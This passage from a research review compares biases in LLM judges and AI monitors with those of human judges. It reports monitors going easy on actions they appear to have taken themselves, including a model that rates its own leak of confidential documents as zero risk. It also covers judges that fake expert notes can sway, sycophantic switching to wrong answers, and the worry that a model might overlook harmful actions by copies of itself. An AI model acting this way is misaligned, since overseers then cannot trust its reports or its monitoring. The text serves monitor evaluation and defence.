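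### False failures and false successes

On four of the five datasets, a false claim that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim that it had succeeded.

| Type of task | False claim of failure | False claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

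A likely reason is that a run fails if it misses even one requirement. A judge needs to find only one doubtful detail, such as the name of an instrument, to accept a false claim of failure, but to accept a false claim of success it has to explain away a defect it has found. Suppose a task has eight requirements, and the note raises the chance that the judge objects to any one of them from 1% to 5%. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 8% to 34%.

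Software fixes are the exception. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' runs on these tasks often included passing tests. Such tests are hard to dispute when the work is good, and the judge can cite them when the note praises bad work. The judges may also have seen this well-known benchmark in training. The experiment doesn't directly support either explanation.

The asymmetry is somewhat reassuring for monitoring, because a false claim of failure causes a false alarm, whereas a false claim of success can let a dangerous action through. But the rates for false claims of success are still high, and highest on software, where developers use many monitors.

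### A model's own previous turn

Sonnet flipped less often than Opus on the software and command-line runs, which Sonnet had produced itself. Brown and colleagues suggest that this was because it favoured its own work. The evidence is weak, since Sonnet also flipped less often than Opus on the other three datasets. A better test keeps the work the same and changes only whether it looks like the judge's own.

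Khullar and colleagues did this with ten models. In the baseline, the user starts a new conversation, supplies an action such as a piece of code, and asks the model to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the same code appears as the model's own last message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the code and rates it in one response. Khullar and colleagues call it self-attribution bias when a model rates an action more favourably in the previous-turn or same-turn format than in the baseline.

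In one of their experiments, the models wrote fixes for bugs in real software and rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which fixes worked. The measure of how well the ratings separated correct fixes from faulty ones was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

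For example, suppose three correct fixes get ratings of 9, 8 and 7, and three faulty ones get 6, 4 and 2. All nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the first faulty fix gets an 8 instead of a 6, it is still below the 9, but it ties with the 8 and is above the 7. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC falls to 7.5/9, or about 0.83.

In their detailed results, Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The monitor's chance of ranking a faulty fix above a correct one therefore rose from about 1 in 100 to 8 or 11 in 100, depending on the format. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which tools for assessing defendants before trial scored between 0.64 and 0.73. The monitor still did well by comparison, though its task was probably easier.

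Adding two points to every rating would not change the AUROC, because the order would stay the same. The AUROC fell, so the ratings of faulty fixes must have risen more than those of correct ones. The model could recognise most of its mistakes, since it did so when the same code came from a user in a new conversation.

The bias also affected ratings of risk. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve code with security weaknesses when the code appeared to be its own. In a simulated office, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

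Telling a model who had written the code made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues kept the baseline format but told a model that the code was its own or another model's, its average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, so a developer who tests for it by adding "you wrote this" to a prompt would probably miss it.

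### Why tests on fixed examples are misleading

When Khullar and colleagues put one model's code into another model's previous turn, the bias was usually small or absent. It was much stronger when the model had written the code itself. The models' ratings therefore seem to depend both on where the text appears and on something recognisable in it. A general preference for familiar writing can't explain why the location matters, because a model's own writing is just as familiar in a new conversation.

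The usual way of testing a monitor can miss this effect. Developers collect a fixed set of good and bad actions, often from other models or from people, and check whether the monitor can tell them apart. But in use, the monitor rates its own code, and in the test on software fixes its AUROC on that code was 0.89 or 0.92, depending on whether the previous-turn or same-turn format was used. With another model's code, the AUROC was 0.99 in both formats, the same as in the baseline, so a developer who tested only on that code would wrongly conclude that the formats are safe.

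The developer may also choose the wrong threshold. Suppose a program accepts any fix rated 7 or more, because almost no faulty fix in the test set scored that high. If the monitor rates its own faulty fixes two points higher, the program will accept those that would otherwise have scored 5 or 6. The developer could not detect this using the fixed examples, however many there were.

Not every model shows this bias. When models rated essays that someone else had written, only three of the ten were more lenient on average if the essay appeared to be theirs, and Gemma 3 27B was 2.4 points harsher. But some models did become more lenient about risky computer actions they hadn't chosen when those actions appeared to be theirs. The conversations were short and simple, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in a newer agent that works for hours is unknown.

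These experiments avoid the main weakness of the Swedish one. The same model rates the same code in both formats, so the difference can't arise because the models that wrote the code were already inclined to approve of it. Both the judges and the models were more favourable to their own work. But the judges were defending a ruling they had thought about, whereas the models were often rating code that nobody had yet asked them to assess.

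Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave like coherent agents may make them evaluate their own actions less critically, but the cause is unknown. Some researchers worry that a capable model could deliberately overlook harmful actions by copies of itself. This bias has a similar result without any plan to deceive, so a monitor that is lenient toward its own actions isn't necessarily scheming.

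## When the same result means the same bias

A language model and a human judge can make the same mistake for different reasons. A tired teacher and a teacher who dislikes the student may both mark an essay too low, but a night's sleep would help only the tired one. A safeguard that works on people may therefore do nothing for a model that makes the same mistake for another reason.

Suppose an LLM judge lowers its score for an essay after seeing that an earlier judge gave it a 2. The change has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

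| Possible cause | Why the score falls | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Habits learned from human text | People follow earlier marks, and the model imitates what people write | The model should share other human errors too |
| Training that rewards agreement | The model has learned that people like answers that agree with them | It should give way to a person's opinion even when it is sure |
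| Continuation of patterns in the context | Text in the prompt makes similar text more likely | A bare number or answer should work with nobody behind it |
| Reasonable use of information | The earlier mark is evidence about the essay | The effect should shrink when the source is unreliable or the judge is sure |

Several of these could operate at once. The averaging calculation for earlier scores tested the last one, and it matched GPT-4.1's behaviour on only one of three prompts.

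### Habits learned from text

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection (pretraining), then learns to follow instructions from a smaller set of examples (finetuning). If models pick up human habits from text, most of their biases should come from pretraining.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by finetuning two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own usual data and each other's, then measuring 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar results than models with the same finetuning data. On a measure of how neatly the models fell into groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by finetuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping explains most of the variation.

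The experiment is better evidence that pretraining matters than that models copy people. On one test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, the standard finetuned T5 scored +0.50 (the human direction) and the standard OLMo scored −0.32 (the opposite direction). Most versions kept the direction of their pretrained model after the swap. Both models learned from large amounts of human writing, so imitation alone can't explain why one showed the reverse of a human bias.

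Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested imitation more directly. They described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, and told the models that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice isn't evidence of a preference for Tenits, since 12 is worth more than 11. But the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when told that people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. This looks like imitation without reasoning, although the researchers also told the models that people treat the two currencies differently, which encourages the mistake.

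In another experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih, GPT-4o read the abstract of a paper on loss aversion and then accepted or rejected a series of bets. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. One paper reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, and after reading its abstract, GPT-4o made choices that implied a weight of 1.79. The weight was 1.04 after a paper that reported 1.07, and 1.09 without any paper. Qwen's choices changed much less. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on a bias can cause the bias in models, even when the research describes the behaviour as a bias. But their prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, so GPT-4o may simply have been choosing as the people in the paper would.

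The evidence suggests that models mostly don't share people's less famous errors, as they would if they had absorbed human habits wholesale. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely, but people tend to lower the sprinkler's probability too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models lowered it more than people did. People also tend to treat two independent causes as if they were connected, but only a minority of the models did.

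Models can also match a human bias without matching what makes it stronger or weaker. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) prompted models to act like people and varied the complexity of the conversation before a choice. In most cases, the models did not reproduce how complexity affected bias in humans.

### Agreement or repetition?

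Many developers also have people compare pairs of answers, then train their models to give more of the kind people prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that some kinds of sycophancy can grow after this training, but describes the evidence about the cause as mostly observational.

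Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate sycophancy from uncertainty. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions, 50 or 100 times each, to measure how consistently each model answered. They then suggested a wrong answer and counted how often the model switched to it. On questions that a model had always answered the same way, the average switching rate was between 10% and 29%, depending on the subject. On the other questions, it was between 30% and 40%. GPT-5.4 switched less often, but it too switched more on questions where its answers had varied.

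Guo and colleagues attribute switching under certainty to sycophancy, but they tested no models without preference training, so they could not check whether that training was the cause. A reasonable adviser would also switch more often when uncertain. However, borderline answers are easy to change, so the extra switching under uncertainty doesn't show that the models were reasoning about the suggestion.

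In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed the person who makes the suggestion. Six small open-weight models answered a question, read six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and then answered again. The table gives the harmful flip rate.

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer, from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
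| The wrong answer, from nobody | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The bare assertion flipped more correct answers than the same words attributed to unnamed people. Even a corrupted log file containing the wrong answer flipped 67.7% of correct answers. These results fit the idea that models continue what is in their context, and are harder to explain as deference to people. Deference is still possible, because a user normally writes the prompt, and a model may treat any unattributed claim in it as the user's own view.

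Repetition alone can't fully explain the effect either. When the six lines named an option that didn't exist, the rate was only 15.2%. In the experiments that gave an agentic judge an expert's note, repeating the note 25 times among the steps of the run did not increase its effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Like the models, people give more weight to expert sources. But people sometimes go along with a group to avoid standing out, and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) points out that a model in such an experiment faces no social penalty for disagreeing. The paper interprets the model's deference as a learned rule of thumb that an expert's label is strong evidence, or a learned habit of complying with such labels.

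A single cause is unlikely to explain every bias. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prompts designed to reduce bias made three models much less likely to favour an option for its place in a list, but made anchoring-type judgments slightly worse. They tested and measured the two kinds of bias differently, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### The conjunction problem

Famous experiments are a natural choice for comparing models with people because the human results are well known, but the model may have read about those results too.

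The best-known example concerns Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose the second option. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

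P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, if she is a teller) ≤ P(teller)

If 50 of 1,000 women who fit the description are bank tellers, and 40 of those 50 are feminists, the probability of being a bank teller is 5% and the probability of being a feminist bank teller is 4%. The usual explanation for why people rate the second as more probable is that they judge how well each option fits the description instead of how probable it is. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes a rival explanation, that people understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters.

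Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev, the typed decision model from the dice experiment, the original problem and an edited version about another person. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original and wrongly in all 500 responses to the edited version, where its average confidence in the wrong answer was about 95%. A researcher who had used only one version would have concluded either that Jev doesn't commit the conjunction fallacy or that it always does, depending on the version.

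They followed this up with 30 new scenarios, which varied in subject, wording, language and how plausible the added detail was. They gave Jev each scenario 500 times, half with the options reversed. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It wasn't guessing, even though that error rate is close to chance, because it got eleven scenarios right every time and nine wrong every time. It was right 52% of the time when the correct option came first and 40% when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

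Jev may have memorised the answer to the Linda problem, which appears in many textbooks, but Imperatrice and colleagues caution that their results don't establish this. Jev also got eleven unfamiliar scenarios right every time, so it can solve a problem it hasn't seen before, and the original may just be one of the easier versions. For comparing models with people, the relevant sample size is 30 scenarios rather than 15,000 responses, because repeating a prompt mostly measures how consistent the model is.

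Familiarity can also cause mistakes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a version of the Linda problem that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. The question contains the answer, but the paper presents the response from OpenAI's o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium". The easy question's resemblance to a harder puzzle seems to have interfered with the model's reasoning.

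Other results did carry over to new versions of the tests. Jev solved all three reworded puzzles in a set designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In every response, it also chose not to put more money into a bad project, whether or not the company had already spent money on it. But like people who commit the sunk-cost fallacy, it gave investing a higher probability when the earlier spending was mentioned, by 5 or 6 percentage points in the classic version and 9 in the edited one.

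*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that on classic tests of human biases, the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier models made. The newer models may reason better, or the tests may have appeared more often in their training data. Only unfamiliar versions of the tests can distinguish between these explanations.

### Bias-like answers in 45 models

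Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, avoided famous wordings by writing 220 scenario templates for eight biases and filling in the details at random. They collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models. The average share of answers that fitted a bias ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%.

These figures show that bias-like answers are common, but not that the models were biased that often. The score counts answers that fit a bias and does not subtract how often the model would have given those answers without the cue. In one of the paper's examples, people start laughing as you enter a room, and you say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that answered at random would appear biased two thirds of the time. In another, you guess which of two people is a therapist and which is an electrician, and it counts as biased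 to say that the one in a dress shirt is the therapist and the one in overalls is the electrician. But the clothes are evidence, because electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues provide a better measure, the excess, which leaves out changes that repetition alone causes. They gave the same bias tests to eight typed decision models, two LLM judges from 2024, and five from 2026, using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The table shows the excess for each cue, in verdicts per 100.

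| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | LLM judges of 2026 | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Most people supposedly prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| A strong model supposedly wrote the worse answer, and a weak one the better | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
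| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| An invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| An emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |

Model names and claimed majorities, like the order of the answers, have little effect on the newest LLM judges. Other biases have changed direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with padding or citations, whereas the newer judges penalise both, so padding now does harm mainly when it is in the better answer. Averaged over all twelve tests, the cues changed 14.0 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median judge of 2026. The newer judges are therefore no less biased overall than GPT-4o, although two models are a small sample of the judges available in 2024. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a model's release date made no significant difference to its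 biases in Chinese criminal cases.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the median 2026 LLM judge's fell from 97% to 30%. A cheerful tone reduced accuracy the least. The same tones in the worse answer had little effect, since the models would have rejected that answer anyway.

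Some of the changed verdicts may be fair. In the tone test, both answers were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, so rewriting it to lament the cruelty of mathematics may have removed that advantage. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every LLM judge, and others changed almost none. Either the judges share a weakness or the rewrites that changed nearly every verdict made the answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues had no human verdicts to show which.

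It is also unclear whether the judges' response to citations is a bias. Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 67% to 31%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%, so the judges marked down whichever answer had the citation. But a careful reader might do the same, since one answer about young birds leaving the nest included a made-up quotation from Nelson Mandela. Only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalize all citations or just bad ones.

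Qwen3.8-27B, one of the LLM judges, changed 6 verdicts in 100 because of a claimed majority. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models built on it, changed 26 and 27. All three share the same pretraining, so the difference in bias must come from something later. It could be the additional training, the format of the request, or the fact that typed decision models don't write an explanation before deciding.

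### Well-calibrated and still biased

Developers of typed decision models advertise calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. Lukassen and colleagues sorted verdicts into groups by confidence and measured the gap in each:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts × |accuracy − average confidence|)

On everyday questions, Perplexity Decider had one of the smallest errors, at 0.07. Yet an invented citation in the better answer changed 38% of its verdicts, the highest rate of any judge. Solar Decide had the largest error, at 0.25, because its confidence averaged 90% but it was right only 67% of the time. It showed a clear bias in just three of the twelve tests, but seven others were inconclusive because its verdicts were so inconsistent.

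A calibrated model can still be biased, because calibration describes how often the model is right across many ordinary prompts. Its probabilities may change when someone adds an irrelevant sentence to one of those prompts.

Low confidence still helps identify verdicts that a cue could change. In most of the tests, the cues changed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. A developer could send the unsure verdicts to a person. But this would not catch the effects of tone or of a citation in the better answer, which also changed many confident verdicts.

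### Consistent sentences

Consistency is just as easy to mistake for fairness. Kev, another typed decision model, gave the same verdict every time Lukassen and colleagues repeated a prompt, but it was biased in eight of the twelve tests, more than any other model of its type.

The same confusion can arise in comparisons with human judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The study suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

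The correct sentence is unknown, so the study used the judges' average as a benchmark. Averaging removes much of the noise, but it keeps any bias the judges share. In the earlier example, the court gives 30 months on average when the right sentence is 24. Measured against that average, a model that always gives 30 gets a perfect score, while one that always gives 24 appears to be wrong by 6 months.

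The study argues that a model which beats the judges on this benchmark is closer than they are to any plausible right answer, but this is not always true. It is true of the model that always gives 30 months, which is off by 6 months, while the judges are typically off by 10 (the square root of their mean squared error of 100). But a model that always gives 36 months also beats the judges on the benchmark, because it is 6 months from their average and they are typically 8 months from it. Its true error is 12 months, which is larger than the judges' 10.

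Less variation is still valuable, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. But we should expect some of the difference when comparing three models with 123 people who have their own views on punishment. To find out whether the models were also less biased, researchers would have to add an irrelevant cue, such as a random sentencing demand, to the two cases and compare how far it shifted the models' and the judges' sentences.

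## Asking the judge to disregard, reason and follow guidelines

Some court safeguards require the judge to disregard information that shouldn't count, give reasons for the decision, or follow a guideline, without otherwise changing the procedure. These are the easiest safeguards to copy for an LLM judge, because a developer only has to add a few lines to the prompt.

### Judges who had to ignore what they knew

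If a jury hears inadmissible evidence, the judge can tell the jurors to disregard it. When there is no jury, the judge who excludes the evidence must also decide the case without considering it. US appeals courts generally presume that judges can do this.

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested that presumption at five judicial conferences. Some judges read a case without inadmissible information, and others read the same case with it. In most scenarios, the second group first had to rule on whether to admit the information.

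In one scenario, a consultant claimed that over breakfast a film studio's owner had promised him a producer's credit. The owner was in a coma and couldn't testify. Some of the judges also read part of a taped conversation in which the consultant told his lawyer that he had got nervous and never asked for the credit. Such conversations are privileged, so a judge who applied the privilege had to disregard the tape.

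The table gives the results for this case and two others. In the second case, the extra information was the sexual history of a woman who said a fellow student had assaulted her. In the third, it was an injured man's old fraud convictions.

| Decision | Never saw the information | Saw it and excluded it | Saw it and admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled for the consultant | 25 of 45 (56%) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
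| Convicted the student | 27 of 55 (49%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Median damages for the injured man | $500,000 | $400,000 | $275,000 |

In the first two cases, excluding the information did little to stop it from influencing the verdict. The evidence from the third case is weaker because the difference between $500,000 and $400,000 could be due to chance.

The judges' own rulings decided which of them are in the last two columns, so those groups weren't random. But the judges who admitted the information presumably found it more persuasive than the others did. Leaving them out of the comparison should therefore make the effect look smaller.

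These results don't show that the judges reasoned badly about the facts. The tape was the best evidence in the consultant's case, and the law excludes it to protect confidential legal advice, not because it is misleading. A judge who ruled against the consultant after hearing it was probably right about what happened at the breakfast, but legally wrong to rely on the tape. A worthless number might be easier to set aside, although most of the German lawyers who threw dice called the result irrelevant and it still influenced their sentences.

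The experiments also had no randomly chosen group of judges who saw the information and were free to use it, so an instruction to disregard something may have some effect, even if it is far from enough. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) reports that dozens of studies of mock jurors have found no reliable way to make them forget inadmissible evidence. In some studies, the jurors paid more attention to the evidence after being told to disregard it.

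Even a specific warning can fail. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents. Wistrich and Rachlinski describe an experiment in which most students still answered 10 cents when the problem came with a hint that this was wrong.

Judges did manage to ignore one kind of information. Knowing that a search had turned up evidence of a crime made little difference to whether they ruled that the police had had good enough grounds for it. Wistrich and Rachlinski think this is because the law on searches is complicated, so judges work through the precedents instead of trusting their first reaction.

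Later research found that confessions the police had obtained illegally did influence the judges in the 2005 experiments, which had seemed to show a second success at disregarding evidence. The judges had also ruled against the prosecution to punish the police, and the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

### A warning about earlier scores

In their experiments on anchoring, Kapetanovic and colleagues similarly told GPT-4.1 to score the answer only by the marking criteria and to disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers or notes about revision. In another prompt, they asked for a step-by-step analysis, with evidence for each criterion, before the score.

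They tested both prompts on one summary, making 100 calls without an earlier score and 400 with one. The last column shows how much the new score rose for each additional point in the earlier score.

| Prompt | No earlier score | With an earlier score | Shift | Rise per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |

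The warning stopped GPT-4.1 from following the size of the earlier score, but did not reduce the total shift. With an earlier score in the prompt, the warning raised the average from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the 4.0 needed for acceptance. It raised the average by about as much when the prompt had no earlier score, so GPT-4.1 scored more generously but was no less biased. A developer who tested the warning only on prompts with earlier scores could easily have mistaken the increase for a reduction in bias.

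The warning worked better on labels. In the compliance task, GPT-4.1 classified 441 text messages, some of which a smaller model had mislabelled. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy with and without a wrong label in the prompt, separately for messages the smaller model had labelled correctly and those it had mislabelled.

| Small model's own label | Prompt | Accuracy without a label | Accuracy with a wrong label | Change (percentage points) |
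|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (219 messages) | Ordinary | 76.3% | 68.5% | −7.8 |
| | Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 |
| | Step by step | 68.0% | 62.6% | −5.5 |
| Wrong (222 messages) | Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% | −10.4 |
| | Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | −7.2 |
| | Step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | −14.4 |

On the 219 messages that the small model had labelled correctly, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy. As with the confessions, though, an average of zero can result from effects that cancel out. With the warning, GPT-4.1 still switched from the right answer to the planted label on seven messages, a harmful flip rate of 4%, compared with 10% under the ordinary prompt. Its total number of correct answers didn't change, so it must also have corrected at least seven mistakes, perhaps by chance.

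Even with the warning, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 7 points on the other 222 messages, which are the ones a second judge is supposed to catch. Across all 441 messages, the figures imply that wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 9 points under the ordinary prompt and about 4 points with the warning. The warning therefore roughly halved the loss in accuracy, though this is a rough calculation with no uncertainty interval.

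The warning may affect scores and labels differently because it blocks only part of their influence. It seems to have stopped GPT-4.1 from using the score itself, but not from treating a text as suspect because it had already failed once. A wrong label misleads mainly through its content, so blocking the use of that content would help more with labels. This is a guess based on one model and two tasks.

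Earlier research that Kapetanovic and colleagues cite is also mixed. One survey found that prompts that made models aware of a bias were effective against it. But a test of GPT-4 and Gemini found that neither telling the models to ignore the anchor nor having them reason step by step fully removed anchoring. When developers can leave the earlier score out of the prompt, doing so avoids the problem.

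### A guard against the expert's note

An instruction to disregard earlier opinions has a cost if some of those opinions are right. Brown and colleagues measured this cost with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agentic judge that received notes from a supposed expert contradicting its verdicts. They tried four remedies:

- The guard instruction was one line in the system prompt. It warned that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial, and told the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
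- The evidence checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each one, and pass the run only if it had evidence for all of them.
- The learned skill was a short set of rules that the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs, such as to verify claims instead of trusting them.
- The sufficiency gate was a second pass that overturned a failing verdict if the judge had not cited a specific failure.

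The table shows how often the note overturned correct verdicts (harmful flips) and corrected wrong ones (helpful flips).

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Improves accuracy if fewer than this share of notes are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 42% |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 37% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | 67% |

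The last column is a calculation from the other two. Let q be the share of the contradicting notes that are true. A remedy makes the judge more accurate overall when

(1 − q) × fall in harmful flips > q × fall in helpful flips

The guard instruction reduces harmful flips by 13 points and helpful ones by 18, so it improves accuracy only if q, the share of notes that are true, is below 13 / (13 + 18) = 0.42. Only about a quarter of the notes in the experiment were true. At that rate, the guard instruction and the learned skill improve accuracy, while the evidence checklist slightly lowers it. If the notes came from a careful human reviewer who was right half the time when disagreeing with the judge, the guard instruction would lower accuracy.

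These thresholds are approximate. The harmful flip rate before any remedy was 18% here but 11% for the same judge in the main experiment, and the threshold for the sufficiency gate depends on differences of only one or two points. The formula also assumes that a remedy doesn't affect the judge's accuracy when there is no note.

Brown and colleagues add that their results for the guard instruction and the learned skill are optimistic, because they wrote both knowing that the danger was a false claim from an authority. A developer who didn't know which cue to expect would probably write a less effective instruction. The sufficiency gate reviews only failing verdicts, so it can't catch a judge that approves bad work because of a false claim of success, which is the more dangerous mistake for a monitor.

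A better remedy would keep the corrections that come from a decisive new check. Brown and colleagues argue that a judge should credit an earlier opinion only when its own investigation supports that opinion, but none of their four remedies achieved this.

### Written reasons and careful thought

Judges often have to explain their decisions in writing, partly so that others can check them. Writing the explanation may also improve the decision. *Blinking on the Bench* argues that judges should use slow deliberation to check their intuitions where they can. Its proposals for encouraging this include more time, written opinions, training with feedback, and checklists.

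There is little evidence that this works on human judges. The rulings on searches support it if Wistrich and Rachlinski are right that working through precedents protected the judges. But in the war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character seems to have swayed many of the US judges even though they gave written reasons. Neither experiment compared judges who had to give reasons with judges who didn't.

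Trying harder doesn't always help people either. Wistrich and Rachlinski report that paying people for the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem doesn't make them more accurate, but does make them more convinced that they should trust their intuition. The Indian loan officers, however, became much less biased by their previous decision when their pay depended on accuracy, so the effect of effort may depend on the bias.

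An LLM judge's nearest equivalent to a written opinion is an analysis that it writes before its verdict. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this on the summary, the anchoring shift grew from −0.43 to −0.63, mostly because scores without an anchor rose. The average score with an anchor was almost the same as under the ordinary prompt (3.83 compared with 3.82).

The rise per point is better evidence that the analysis did harm. An earlier score of 1 instead of 3.9 lowered the new score by about 0.8 points under the ordinary prompt (2.9 × 0.27) and by about 1.5 with step-by-step analysis (2.9 × 0.51), even though GPT-4.1 was told to base its score only on that analysis. Perhaps a low earlier score made it look for faults, and the longer analysis gave it more room to find them. The step-by-step prompt also used 18% more tokens than the ordinary one, compared with 6% more for the warning.

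On the compliance messages, step-by-step analysis helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the small model's mistakes but lowered its accuracy on the messages the small model had labelled correctly. It did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong labels on either group.

A milder approach is to ask the judge to be careful without making it write anything. Bessis and colleagues tried three such prompts on the six Polish criminal cases. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, the second to take its time and reason meticulously, and the third to be ready to justify its judgment with specific details of the case. The table shows how each prompt changed the order effect, which is how much higher the model rated guilt, on a scale from 1 to 10, when the incriminating evidence came last.

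| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average order effect with the ordinary prompt | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Change with "legal expert" | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Change with "meticulous" | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Change with "justify" | −0.16 | +0.39 |

Only two of the six changes are too large to be easily explained by chance. The "meticulous" prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about a fifth, and the "justify" prompt roughly doubled GPT-5.2's. A developer who used the "meticulous" prompt on GPT-4o would have gained nothing by keeping it after an upgrade.

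None of the prompts reliably changed GPT-4o's tendency to give a higher guilt rating after an interim rating. For GPT-5.2, the "legal expert" and "justify" prompts both strengthened that tendency. Asking a model to play an expert didn't reduce its bias on either measure.

These results are weaker evidence about written reasons than the name "justify" suggests, because the models could return only a number and never wrote a justification. People who expect to explain themselves might think harder before they decide, but there is little reason to assume that a model does the same when it has no room to write. Bessis and colleagues left out step-by-step reasoning on purpose, because a written analysis could act like another interim judgment and confuse the results.

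Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason privately before it rated the security risk of code. More reasoning had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias, the model's leniency toward code that appeared to be its own. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, and they suggest this may be because the conversation then looked less like one in which the model had just written the code.

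It isn't surprising that extra thinking fails here, since the models had enough ability and time to recognise most of their mistakes when they saw the same code in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also tried phrases such as "judge this fairly" in those new conversations, which changed the ratings only slightly, but they did not test such phrases where the bias was strong.

### Guidelines in court

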